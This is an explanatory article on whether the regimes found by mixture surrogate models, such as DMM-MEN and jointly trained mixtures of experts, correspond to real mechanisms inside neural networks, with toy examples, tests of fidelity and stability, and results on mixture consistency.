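# Do the behavioral regimes found by mixture surrogates match mechanisms inside neural networks?

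## Surrogates, regimes and mechanisms, and what a match would require

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that people fit to imitate a complicated one they cannot read. Here the complicated model is a trained neural network, and the surrogate may be a linear equation, a list of rules or a small decision tree. One equation is usually too crude to imitate a whole network, so a mixture surrogate uses several simple models, each for one group of inputs. Researchers call such a group a regime. For example, a surrogate for a network that prices houses might use one equation for city flats and another for farmhouses.

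The two groups may reflect two pricing procedures inside the network and something that picks between them, or they may be an artifact of the surrogate. Its designer allowed two equations, required both to be linear and chose how to measure a good fit. The surrogate's prior is the set of all such assumptions made before it is fitted to the network.

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function is the ReLU, which outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. A network built only from such units is exactly linear on each of many regions of its input space. The network's activations are the outputs of its units on a given input. Large language models, which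 predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), also have attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text.

### The mixture formula

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the general method of training a model from a readable family to approximate a complicated "teacher". It distinguishes two standards for the approximation. Exact equivalence requires the two models to agree on every input in the domain. Fidelity measures only how closely their outputs agree on the inputs tested, and it is the standard that mixture surrogates normally have to meet.

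A mixture surrogate with K simple models has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\,e_k(x)$$

where the $e_k$ are the simple models, or experts, and $g$ is the router, which gives each expert a weight for the input $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to one. If the router gives weights 0.9 and 0.1 to two experts that predict 200 and 300, the surrogate predicts 210. When one weight is close to one and the rest are close to zero, each input effectively belongs to one expert, and the regimes are easy to read off.

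*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) uses this form with linear experts and warns that the router can do much of the predicting itself. If the router learns its groups from the inputs alone and is trained for prediction accuracy, the groups may be new structure in the surrogate that reflects nothing inside the network.

Other methods first find the groups by clustering, then fit or interpret them. In k-means, the most familiar clustering method, the user picks a number K and the program places K centers among the data points. It then assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The points may be inputs, activations or attributions. An attribution is a score for how much one input feature or internal component contributed to an output. A simple way to get one is to delete a sentence from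 a prompt and record how far the answer shifts. K-means returns K groups even when the points are evenly spread and contain no groups.

### Mechanisms and how researchers look for them

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities whose organization produces a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies this definition to neural networks and contrasts mechanistic models with descriptive ones, which capture a regularity but not the causal structure behind it. A surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs is descriptive in this sense, however well it fits.

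The parts of a network include units, attention heads and whole layers. Researchers usually describe a proposed mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of these parts and the connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes the two interventions researchers rely on most. Ablation disables a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and shows what the output loses. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's activation from the first run into the second, continues the second run, and shows whether its output moves toward the first run's output.

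Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the network it approximates. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity even if none of its parts corresponds to anything in the network. Faithfulness measures how much of a behavior survives when researchers disable everything in the network outside a given circuit. Barez and colleagues call this sufficiency, and note that researchers often count a circuit as faithful only if removing it also destroys the behavior.

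### Two small functions that mislead a surrogate

A network could compute $y=x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 1 in the same way for every input, through one unit that squares what it receives. If we fit K straight lines to this network, one on each of K equal intervals, each interval is 2/K wide. The best straight line on an interval of width w misses the parabola by at most w²/8, so the largest error is (2/K)²/8 = 1/(2K²). For K = 4, that is about 0.031, on outputs that run from 0 to 1.

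This surrogate describes four regimes, with slopes of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, but the network contains no such regimes. There are four because of the error tolerance that the person fitting the lines chose. A tolerance of 0.05 requires four pieces, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires eight.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x).$$

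For positive x, the first unit outputs 2x and the second is off. For negative x, the first is off and the second outputs −2x, which the network subtracts, so the result is again 2x. One straight line fits the output perfectly, so any mixture surrogate that favors fewer experts will return a single regime. Yet positive and negative inputs depend on different units. Ablating the first unit changes the output for x = 3 from 6 to 0 but leaves the output for x = −3 at −6. Patching supports the same conclusion, because copying the first unit's activation from the run on 3 into the run on −3 changes the output there from −6 to 0.

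Sometimes the regimes do match, and a slight change to the two-unit network is enough to make it happen. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives this gate, for a control input b that is 0 or 1, a value v between −1 and 1, and a constant M greater than 1:

$$g(b,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v-M(1-b))-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v-M(1-b)).$$

When b is 1, the M terms vanish and v passes through. When b is 0, they push both units below zero and the output is 0. A surrogate given b as an input would return two regimes, "copy v" and "output nothing", and both would be real, since b switches the units off. But nobody could tell this gate from the parabola by looking only at the surrogate.

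The problem is not limited to such tiny functions. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyzed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can share internal representations without computing the same function, and can compute the same function with different representations. Requiring low generalization error or robustness to input noise did not remove this freedom, but requiring robustness to noise in the network's own parameters did limit it. This is one reason to think that some networks have less room for arbitrary internals than the toy examples suggest.

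### Four tests of a match

**Fidelity on new inputs** is the weakest test and the most common. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures it for linear surrogates as R², which is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared difference from the network to the variance of the network's output. On the parabola, with evenly spread inputs and least-squares lines, R² for K pieces is 1 − 1/K⁴, so four pieces score 0.996.

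A low fidelity score is informative because it can rule out a surrogate as a description of the network. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80 percent of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but fell to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth, so the surrogate does not describe what the network does for poor districts.

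A high score is much less conclusive, because a surrogate can match a network's predictions without the same underlying reasoning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a separate check for internal agreement for this reason. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap by using one language model as a stand-in for another. Across eleven models answering yes-or-no questions, the median squared correlation between pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, which they obtained by deleting sentences from the prompt.

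They also found that, for one pair of models, agreement was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 on questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 on questions whose true answer was no. Much of the overall score came from the difference between the two groups. A mixture surrogate can likewise score well overall by getting the average of each regime right, even if its experts predict poorly within the regimes. Fidelity should therefore be measured separately in each regime.

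**Stability** means that the same regimes come back when someone repeats the fit with another random seed, another sample or other settings. Regimes that don't come back were probably artifacts of the fit. How strongly a stable result supports the regimes depends on what the researcher varied. With K fixed at four, every good fit to the parabola puts the boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but with K at five they move to ±0.2 and ±0.6. A researcher who changed only the seed would have missed this. Real regimes can also fail the test if the method cuts them too finely. In an idealized analysis, Cheng and colleagues show that raising the number of regimes can improve the approximation while making assignments less stable.

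**A random-partition control** repeats the whole analysis on randomly drawn groups to see how much apparent structure comes from splitting alone. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) shows why this is useful. In one late layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, it identifies seven neurons that are on for most tokens and an eighth that tends to fire when they are off. The eighth neuron and the other seven were almost mutually exclusive, at 95.8 percent on average, but 220 of 1,000 random sets of neurons with similar firing rates were even more exclusive, so this figure is weak evidence of a switch. A second measurement gave stronger evidence. As the number of active neurons among the seven fell from seven to none, the eighth neuron's firing rate rose by 94.3 percentage points, while the largest rise in any random set was 53.5.

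Still, beating a random control shows only that the groups capture some structure, which may be just a smooth curve. Assigning the parabola's inputs to four groups at random and fitting a line to each gives an R² of about zero. A fairer control keeps the groups as intervals but places the three cuts at random, which gives an average R² of about 0.93. The four equal intervals beat both controls even though the network has only one rule.

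**Interventions** are the strongest test. A match requires that changing some part of the network disrupts one regime but not another, and the evidence is stronger if changing a different part does the reverse. The two-unit network passes, although a surrogate would never have found its two groups. The parabola finally fails here, because ablating the squaring unit disrupts all four regimes together. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score, which is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behavior divided by its combined effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. They also recommend comparing the results with those from ablating random parts of the same size.

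Even this test can mislead. If a network has redundant pathways, removing one may not change the output, so an ablation without effect does not prove that the network wasn't using the part. A part whose influence grows steadily with the input will seem to matter only for the "high" group, even though no boundary separates it from the "low" group. Ruling this out requires checking the part's effect on inputs near the supposed boundary.

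The most serious difficulty is that several incompatible accounts can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to test whether the network's internal states behaved like the algorithm's. They found 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Interventions can therefore refute a proposed mechanism, and can show that a part matters to one regime, but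 they may not identify a single correct account of how that part works.

### Switches, or one computation cut into pieces

There is a good theoretical reason to expect real switches between methods. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) considers two equally common kinds of problem and two methods for solving them. Each method is unbiased on its own kind of problem and off by Δ on the other. Any fixed blend of the two methods has an average excess squared error of at least Δ²/4. A solver that picks the right method each time has no excess error, so training should reward a network that learns to pick.

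Zhang and Ma then trained transformers, the usual architecture of language models, on small regression problems that favored different statistical methods, using a prompt format that did not reveal which method was appropriate. The answers of a model with 306 million parameters tracked the appropriate method with a score of 84.1 out of 100, against 59.7 for a fixed blend, and targeted edits to activations could change which method its answers resembled. Zhang and Ma acknowledge that their argument does not apply to a blend whose weights vary smoothly with the input. They tested one such blend, and it came closer to the transformers than the fixed blend did but still fell short. That counts against this particular blend, but other continuous ones remain possible.

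More direct evidence comes from intervening on the mechanism that switches a model between behaviors. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) did this in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. With the input held fixed, copying attention patterns from a run that led to a two-hop answer (one that takes two lookups in a row) into a run that led to a one-hop answer raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. About a third of the answers were still not two-hop, so attention is a large part of this switch but perhaps not all of it.

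A representation that looks continuous can also be a set of separate states. Language models represent the seven days of the week as points around a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around this ring at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The arcs between days did not encode the time of day either. Mentioning an hour shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and moving along the ring barely altered the hour that the model predicted. The changes between days were less abrupt when they steered at a late layer, so the answer depends somewhat on the layer.

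The best example for the other side is a real case that closely resembles the parabola. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires a running count of characters. An automatic decomposition of the activations produced ten features, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Anyone clustering on those features could easily report ten regimes of line position.

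But neighboring features overlap, and at most counts two are active together. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a single curve through a six-dimensional space, and each of the ten features covers a stretch of it. The features reappeared when the researchers changed the size of the decomposition, so they would do well on a stability test. Removing the six-dimensional space did serious damage only where the next token was a line break, unlike removing a random space of the same size. This intervention supports only the boundary between line breaking and everything else, not the nine boundaries between the ten features.

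It is harder to tell whether Balogh's neurons act as a switch or a smooth dial. Their on/off states predicted which tokens needed nonlinear processing about as accurately as their exact values did (79.2 against 78.8 percent), which favors a switch, but the exact values better predicted how much processing followed. Removing the layer's feed-forward block, which contains these neurons, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3 percent where none of the seven default neurons was on and by 10.1 percent where all of them were. Balogh takes this as confirmation that the routing is functional. But the block's output is also about 2.8 times larger in the cases where removal did more harm, and the same pattern would be expected if the output were turned up smoothly. The experiment also removed the whole block, whereas testing the claim about separate regimes requires removing a part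 that serves only one of them.

A surrogate can be useful whichever side is right. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a proposed one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, on which rival explanations are acceptable as long as they predict or allow control. By that standard, the four lines on the parabola are a good surrogate, because they give the network's output to within 0.031 and are quick to use.

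However, the fitted lines are useful only for predicting the network's output within the fitted range. At x = 2, outside that range, the last line gives about 2.5 and the network gives 4. An engineer who tried to repair only the steepest of the four regimes would find no corresponding part of the network to repair. A surrogate can also predict the network better than it predicts real outcomes. On a set of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate agreed with the network at an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the real costs, where a plain linear regression trained directly on the data reached 0.78.

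## A Bayesian mixture of regressions fitted to a network's outputs

*Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a mixture surrogate called DMM-MEN ("Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets"). The method treats a network as a black box and fits several linear regressions to its outputs. The coefficients of each regression explain the individual decisions it covers. Because many inputs share a regression, the coefficients also show broadly which input features the network is sensitive to.

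### From queries to components

The method starts by running the network on a set of inputs and recording the outputs. A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Straight lines run below zero and above one, which probabilities cannot do, so the method takes one class at a time and converts its probability p to log(p/(1 − p)). This logit transformation turns 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into about 4.6 and 0.999 into about 6.9. The method then fits the mixture

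$$p(y_i\mid x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,N(y_i\mid x_i\beta_j,\ \sigma_j^2).$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, a list of features such as pixel brightnesses, and $y_i$ is the network's transformed output for it. Each of the J components is a linear regression with coefficients $\beta_j$, which predicts $x_i\beta_j$ with error variance $\sigma_j^2$. $N(y\mid m,s^2)$ is the height at y of a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and $\pi_j$ is the weight of component j.

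A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all the unknown quantities, and the data turn it into a posterior. For the weights, Guo and colleagues use a truncated Dirichlet process, which works like breaking pieces off a stick of length one:

$$\pi_1=u_1,\qquad \pi_j=u_j\prod_{l=1}^{j-1}(1-u_l),\qquad u_j\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha).$$

Each $u_j$ is a random fraction with mean 1/(1 + α). The first component gets the fraction $u_1$ of the stick, the next gets the fraction $u_2$ of what remains, and so on, until component J gets the rest. A full Dirichlet process would keep breaking the stick forever, but here the user caps the number of components at J. The concentration parameter α controls how evenly the stick breaks. It has a gamma prior, so the data can influence it.

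The coefficients have an elastic-net prior, whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda_1\sum_l|\beta_{jl}|+\lambda_2\sum_l\beta_{jl}^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

where $\beta_{jl}$ is component j's coefficient for feature l. The λ₁ term, known as the lasso, pushes weak coefficients toward zero. The λ₂ term, known as ridge, shrinks large ones and helps correlated features, such as neighboring pixels, to enter or leave the regression together. The method keeps several pairs of λ₁ and λ₂ and assigns each component to one of them, so one component can rely on a few pixels and another on many.

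No formula gives the posterior directly, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random search that visits each possible setting in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round reassigns inputs to components and components to penalties, then redraws the coefficients. Swapping the names of components 1 and 2 does not change the fit, so the names can swap during a run, and an average over "component 1" would then blend two regressions. A relabeling algorithm prevents this by matching up the components from different rounds.

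Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built a related method, *LEMNA*, for security software such as malware classifiers. It uses the same kind of mixture with a fused lasso, which penalizes differences between the coefficients of neighboring features. According to *Explaining DL*, the code page for both methods, the penalty depends on the type of input, with elastic net used for images and fused lasso for sequences. That is sensible, but it means that the differences between components partly reflect the designer's assumptions about the inputs.

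### Components need not be regions

In the general mixture formula, the router's weights can depend on the input. In DMM-MEN, $\pi_j$ is the same for every input, and the probability that input i belongs to component j is

$$P(z_i=j\mid x_i,y_i)=\frac{\pi_j\,N(y_i\mid x_i\beta_j,\sigma_j^2)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,N(y_i\mid x_i\beta_l,\sigma_l^2)},$$

where $z_i$ is the number of the component. This depends on the output $y_i$ as well as the input. Roughly, each input goes to whichever regression comes closest to the answer that the network has already given.

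A component can therefore contain inputs from separate regions. Suppose a network outputs 1 for x between 0 and 1, 0 for x between 1 and 2, and 1 again for x between 2 and 3. Two flat lines fit these outputs perfectly, and the line at 1 covers both the first and third intervals, whether or not the network handles them in the same way.

Constant weights also limit what the surrogate can predict. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (Do, Do and Nguyen, 2025) explains that the mean prediction of a regression mixture is the weighted average of its components' predictions. If the weights are constant and the components are linear, this average is a single linear function. For example, a network that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1 can be represented by a mixture of the lines y = x and y = −x, each with a weight of one half. The surrogate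 is exact, with an R² of 1, if we use the network's output to choose the line. But if we have only x, the mean prediction is 0 everywhere and R² is −3, which is worse than always guessing the average output.

The fidelity scores in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), don't show that the mixture could predict the network's answer to a new image. The paper reports errors between 0.0017 and 0.0264 across the ten handwritten digits, compared with 0.1530 to 0.4284 for LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each input. It measures error on the training samples, and it describes choosing for each sample the regression that best approximates the network's known prediction. Errors obtained this way show that at least one regression in the mixture comes close to each known answer.

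Other Dirichlet process mixtures avoid this problem. In *Nonlinear Models Using Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Shahbaba and Neal (2007) also model the distribution of each component's inputs, so a new input's position helps select its component. A router trained to choose a component from the input also solves the problem.

The method also cannot represent a mechanism that classes share, because it fits a separate mixture to each class. If the network used one stroke detector for both 4s and 9s, no component could reflect that, since the method fits one mixture only to images of 4s and another only to images of 9s. Guo, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the important pixels for 4 and 9 looked similar and suggested that the network might have trouble telling the two digits apart. A shared mechanism would be another explanation for the similarity.

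### How many components the prior expects

Under the prior, the stick-breaking formula gives the j-th weight a mean of (1/(1 + α)) · (α/(1 + α))^(j−1). Shahbaba and Neal give the probability that the i-th sample starts a new component as α/(i − 1 + α). Summing this over all the samples gives the prior expected number of components that contain at least one sample.

| α | Expected first three weights | Occupied components, 1,000 samples | Occupied components, 6,000 samples |
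|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | about 7.5 | about 9 |
| 5 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 | about 27 | about 36 |

The larger sample is roughly the number of training images per digit in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The figures ignore the cap J. Before querying the network, a user who fixed α at 5 would expect more than three times as many regimes as one who fixed it at 1. The gamma prior on α lets the data correct a poor guess, but how much they correct it is a separate question.

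### What the image experiments tested

Guo and colleagues tested DMM-MEN on a simple network trained on MNIST and on convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For each class, they used the mixture to rank the 784 pixels in the images by importance.

The researchers drew random samples containing 30 percent of the training images. In images that the network had assigned to a class, they blanked the top 50, 75, 100, 125 or 150 pixels for that class. In the other images, they set the same pixels to their average value within the class. They then counted how many images the network assigned to the class. They repeated the procedure 50 times and used randomly chosen pixels as a baseline. Changing only the top 50 or 75 pixels greatly altered the classifications, while changing random pixels had no significant effect. The 95 percent confidence intervals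 did not overlap.

They also built artificial images by filling in the top pixels and giving the rest random values. With 50 top pixels filled in, the network assigned about half of these images to the intended class. When they filled in 150 randomly chosen pixels instead, the rate stayed extremely low.

To test explanations of individual decisions, the researchers kept only the 20 segments of each image that the mixture ranked as most important and blanked the rest. The network classified 100 percent of the clothing pictures correctly, compared with 98.32 percent when the segments were chosen by LIME and 90.10 percent when they were chosen by SHAP, another explanation method. On photographs from ImageNet, with ten segments each, it classified 85.6 percent correctly with the mixture's segments, 66.05 percent with LIME's and 14.20 percent with SHAP's. But for those photographs the researchers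 fitted the mixture to random variations of one image at a time, so no component described the dataset as a whole.

These experiments are good evidence that the method finds pixels the networks rely on. They don't establish whether the components are real, because the tested pixel maps have one pattern per class, and a single regression for each class might have picked out much the same pixels. Testing the components would require a baseline of random groups of images, but the experiments used random pixels.

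A direct test would take two components within one class that depend on different pixels, blank each set of pixels separately, and check whether this harms the network's predictions more on that component's images than on the other's. Even a positive result would show only that the two groups of images depend on different parts of the input. Upright and slanted 1s occupy different pixels, so they would probably pass this test even if the network processed both with the same units.

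In the 2017 version, Guo, Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup posts. The four words the method ranked as most important matched those with the highest weights in the model. Because the model has one fixed weight per word, it applies the same linear rule to every post, so a mixture that mirrored it should need only one component. Counting the components could have been a stricter check, but the comparison covered only the words.

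### Can a mixture recover the true number?

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the data actually come from a fixed number of components. A method is consistent if its posterior probability for the true number of components approaches one as the data accumulate.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, showed that Dirichlet process mixtures can get the number of clusters wrong even in a simple case. Their data came from one bell curve, and their mixture used bell curves of the same width. As the data grew, the posterior probability of a single cluster went to zero.

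The reason is clearest when α = 1. The prior probability that all n points share one cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular point is alone and the others are together is only 1/(n(n − 1)), but any of the n points could be the one alone, so the total is 1/(n − 1). The two arrangements are therefore almost equally likely under the prior, however large n is. The data don't strongly favor one cluster either, because giving one point its own bell curve worsens the fit by at most a roughly constant factor. These single-point splits alone keep the posterior probability of one cluster below about 0.74 in the limit of large n. When splits that separate two, three or more points from the rest are also counted, that probability goes to zero.

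In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison proved that inconsistency holds for many types of component, whatever their true number. Their simulations with four true components typically produced four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to a broader family of priors but notes that merging and trimming components after the fit may restore some consistency.

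Miller and Harrison's theorems assume a fixed α, but DMM-MEN lets α vary, which may help. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that a suitable prior on α can restore consistency in cases where every fixed α fails. However, their general theorem requires non-overlapping components with limited range, and DMM-MEN's Gaussian components have unlimited range. It is also unclear how much these limiting results tell us about a real dataset. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that the speed of convergence is unknown and that the choice of α may matter more with finite data.

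A more serious problem for surrogates is that the components may have the wrong shape. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied mixtures with a prior on the number of components, which are consistent when the model is exactly right. They proved that if the data deviate even slightly from a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the amount of data grows. On gene-expression data, the posterior seemed to settle on one number at each sample size, but that number rose as they added data. If the prior sets a maximum, the posterior typically concentrates at that maximum.

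Their theorem covers ordinary mixtures, so it applies to mixtures of regressions only by analogy. But a network's outputs almost certainly violate DMM-MEN's assumptions. The outputs contain no bell-shaped noise, and with more than two classes the logit is generally curved even where the network's raw scores are linear. We can therefore expect the same pattern as with the parabola discussed earlier, where more queries let the data support more short lines. The number of regimes may then depend more on the number of queries and the cap J than on the network.

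Do and colleagues proved that if the regression model is correct and regularity conditions hold, a mixture of regressions with a prior on the number of components recovers the true number. They also found that when a model has too many components, its coefficient estimates converge slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The predicted distribution of outputs still converges at the faster rate.

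Even a mixture with the right number of components can have the wrong lines. Hennig (2000) gave counterexamples in *Identifiability of Models for Clusterwise Linear Regression* to what researchers had long assumed, according to Noel and Schiltz in *Identifiability of Finite Mixture Models with underlying Normal Distribution*. In a simple example from Grün and Leisch (2007), *Finite Mixtures of Generalized Linear Regression Models*, a feature can be 0 or 1. At 0, the outputs cluster around 1 and 2, and at 1 they cluster around −1 and 4, with all clusters equally common. One pair of lines connects 2 to 4 and 1 to −1, with slopes of 2 and −2. Another connects 2 to −1 and 1 to 4, with slopes of −3 and 3. Both pairs describe the data equally well. More data at the same two values would not help to choose between them, but a third feature value or unequal component weights would help.

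Hennig's condition guarantees a unique answer if it takes more hyperplanes to cover all the inputs than there are components. Image data can easily fail this condition. Suppose a pixel near the edge is dark in every image but one. One hyperplane covers all the images where the pixel is dark and another covers the remaining image, so the condition cannot guarantee uniqueness even for two components. Either component could fit the remaining image perfectly by adjusting its coefficient for that pixel, so the elastic-net prior, which favors smaller coefficients, would influence which regime the image was assigned to.

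### Good predictions from groups that do not exist

Miller and Harrison call Dirichlet process mixtures superb for estimating distributions. They see the inconsistency as a problem with using these models to count components, not as a defect of the models. Extra components with tiny weights barely change the predicted distribution, so a mixture can be accurate even when its number of components is meaningless.

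Shahbaba and Neal's simulations support this. They generated 50 datasets from a smooth curved function, trained each model on 100 points and tested it on the other 9,900. Their mixture classified 77.8 percent of the test points correctly, against 75.6 percent for a model with quadratic terms and 73.5 percent for a decision tree. As with the parabola, the linear pieces did well although the data were not generated from clusters.

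DMM-MEN's components may work in the same way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one component is sometimes not enough to approximate the network around an input, and suggest combining the coefficients of several components when that happens. This is reasonable for finding which pixels matter for an image. But if an explanation can draw on several components, the boundaries between them are unlikely to match switches inside the network.

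## Mixtures whose router is trained together with the experts

Unlike DMM-MEN, most mixtures have a router that computes the weights from the input, and training adjusts the router and the experts at the same time. The groups depend on which division of the inputs lowers the training loss, and nobody sets them in advance.

### How joint training divides the inputs

Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, use a loss that dates from the early 1990s. For one input with target y, expert predictions $e_k$ and router weights $g_k$, it is, up to a constant,

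$$L=-\log\sum_k g_k\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-e_k)^2\right).$$

In a surrogate, the target y would be the network's output. Training makes many small changes that lower L. The size of each change depends on the expert's share of the credit for the input:

$$r_k=\frac{g_k\exp(-\frac12(y-e_k)^2)}{\sum_j g_j\exp(-\frac12(y-e_j)^2)}.$$

The gradient moves expert k's prediction toward the target in proportion to $r_k(y-e_k)$. It changes the router's score for expert k in proportion to $r_k-g_k$, so the score rises if the expert did better than its current weight $g_k$ implied.

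Suppose two experts have equal weights and miss the target by 1 and 2. Their shares are 0.82 and 0.18. The push is 0.82 on the closer expert and 0.36 on the other, so the expert that was already better improves faster. The router's score for it also rises, which gives it a larger share on similar inputs later. If the other expert is closer on a different kind of input, the same process favors it there, and the two specialize. If one expert is ahead almost everywhere, it takes over almost all inputs, which researchers call collapse.

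Two identical experts with equal weights would receive identical updates and never separate, so the first differences between experts come from random starting weights. Training then amplifies those differences. Small advantages in learning speed also matter. Krishnamurthy and Watkins, in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, gave two linear experts different learning rates, and over ten runs the faster one received more of the data throughout training.

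Designers often add a penalty to prevent collapse, and in a surrogate this penalty becomes part of the prior. A common one totals the weight each expert receives over a batch of inputs and penalizes the standard deviation of these totals divided by their mean. It favors groups of equal size, even if the network being imitated handles 95 percent of inputs one way and 5 percent another. Ismail and colleagues use a gentler penalty that mainly discourages idle experts and lets the groups differ in size.

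### When the router does the predicting

Suppose one expert always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1. The mixture's output is then the router's weight on the second expert, so a neural router could reproduce almost any function with values between 0 and 1. Forcing the router to pick a single expert doesn't help much. With 20 constant experts spaced evenly from 0.025 to 0.975, a router that picks the nearest value is never off by more than 0.025. The experts are easy to read, but the router does all of the computation. REALM avoids this problem by fixing its router before fitting the experts.

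Ismail and colleagues trained their mixtures on real data as replacements for neural networks, so most of their regimes describe a new model rather than an existing one. They tried both simple and powerful routers, and their experts were linear regressions or soft decision trees, whose branches blend gradually into each other. They trained the router and experts together, then froze the experts and trained the router further. For each prediction, the mixture uses only the expert with the highest weight.

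On a dataset of store sales, they used 20 experts and measured the root-mean-square error. A standard neural network scored 458.

| Type of expert | One expert, no router | 20 experts, linear router | 20 experts, neural router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1,499 | 1,299 | 671 |
| Soft decision tree | 1,181 | 821 | 548 |

With linear experts, splitting the data with a linear router lowered the error by about 200, and switching to a neural router lowered it by a further 627. With tree experts, which are more capable, the linear router lowered the error by 360 and the neural router by a further 273. The mixture therefore depended more on the neural router, which people can't interpret, when the experts were simpler. Some of the neural router's gain may come from the experts fitting their groups better, since a better router also gives them better groups to learn from.

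A synthetic test shows that a simple expert's coefficients can give the wrong rule even when the router groups most samples correctly. The target equaled one of three features, depending on the part of the data. The linear and neural routers both sent most samples to a suitable expert. With the linear router, each expert's largest weight was on the correct feature, but with the neural router, the largest weight of the expert for the first feature was on the second.

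For data ordered in time, Ismail and colleagues also penalize changes of expert between consecutive steps. Removing this penalty increased error more than removing any other part of the method they tested. With linear experts, the errors rose from 1,299 to 1,482 and from 671 to 844. But the penalty also means that a regime that lasts for weeks is partly a product of the training objective.

One version of the method adds an existing neural network as an expert. A first router chooses between the network and the simple experts. It could send 43 percent of the sales data to soft trees with an overall error of 452, slightly lower than the network's own error. This identifies inputs on which simple models are accurate enough, but it doesn't show that the network processes those inputs differently from the rest.

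### Carving experts out of an image classifier

In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) fit their experts to a trained network. They hypothesize that an image classifier contains several interpretable models, each for a different portion of the data.

The method translates the classifier's activations into named concepts, such as "grey legs" for a bird. It then trains an expert that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts and can be written as logical rules. A router, trained at the same time, decides from the concepts which images the expert handles. The router must accept at least a set share of the images, and the loss counts the expert's disagreements with the classifier only on the accepted images. Next, the method retrains the classifier's last layers to reproduce what the expert left unexplained, and repeats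 the procedure on the retrained classifier. It stops when the experts cover 90 percent of the images or when the retrained classifier's accuracy falls below 70 percent.

On photographs of 200 bird species, one classifier was 92 percent accurate. Six experts covered 95 percent of the test images with 91 percent accuracy. The experts used different concepts for the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, a solid belly pattern appeared only in the first expert's rules, a multicolored back only in the second's, and grey legs only in the fourth's.

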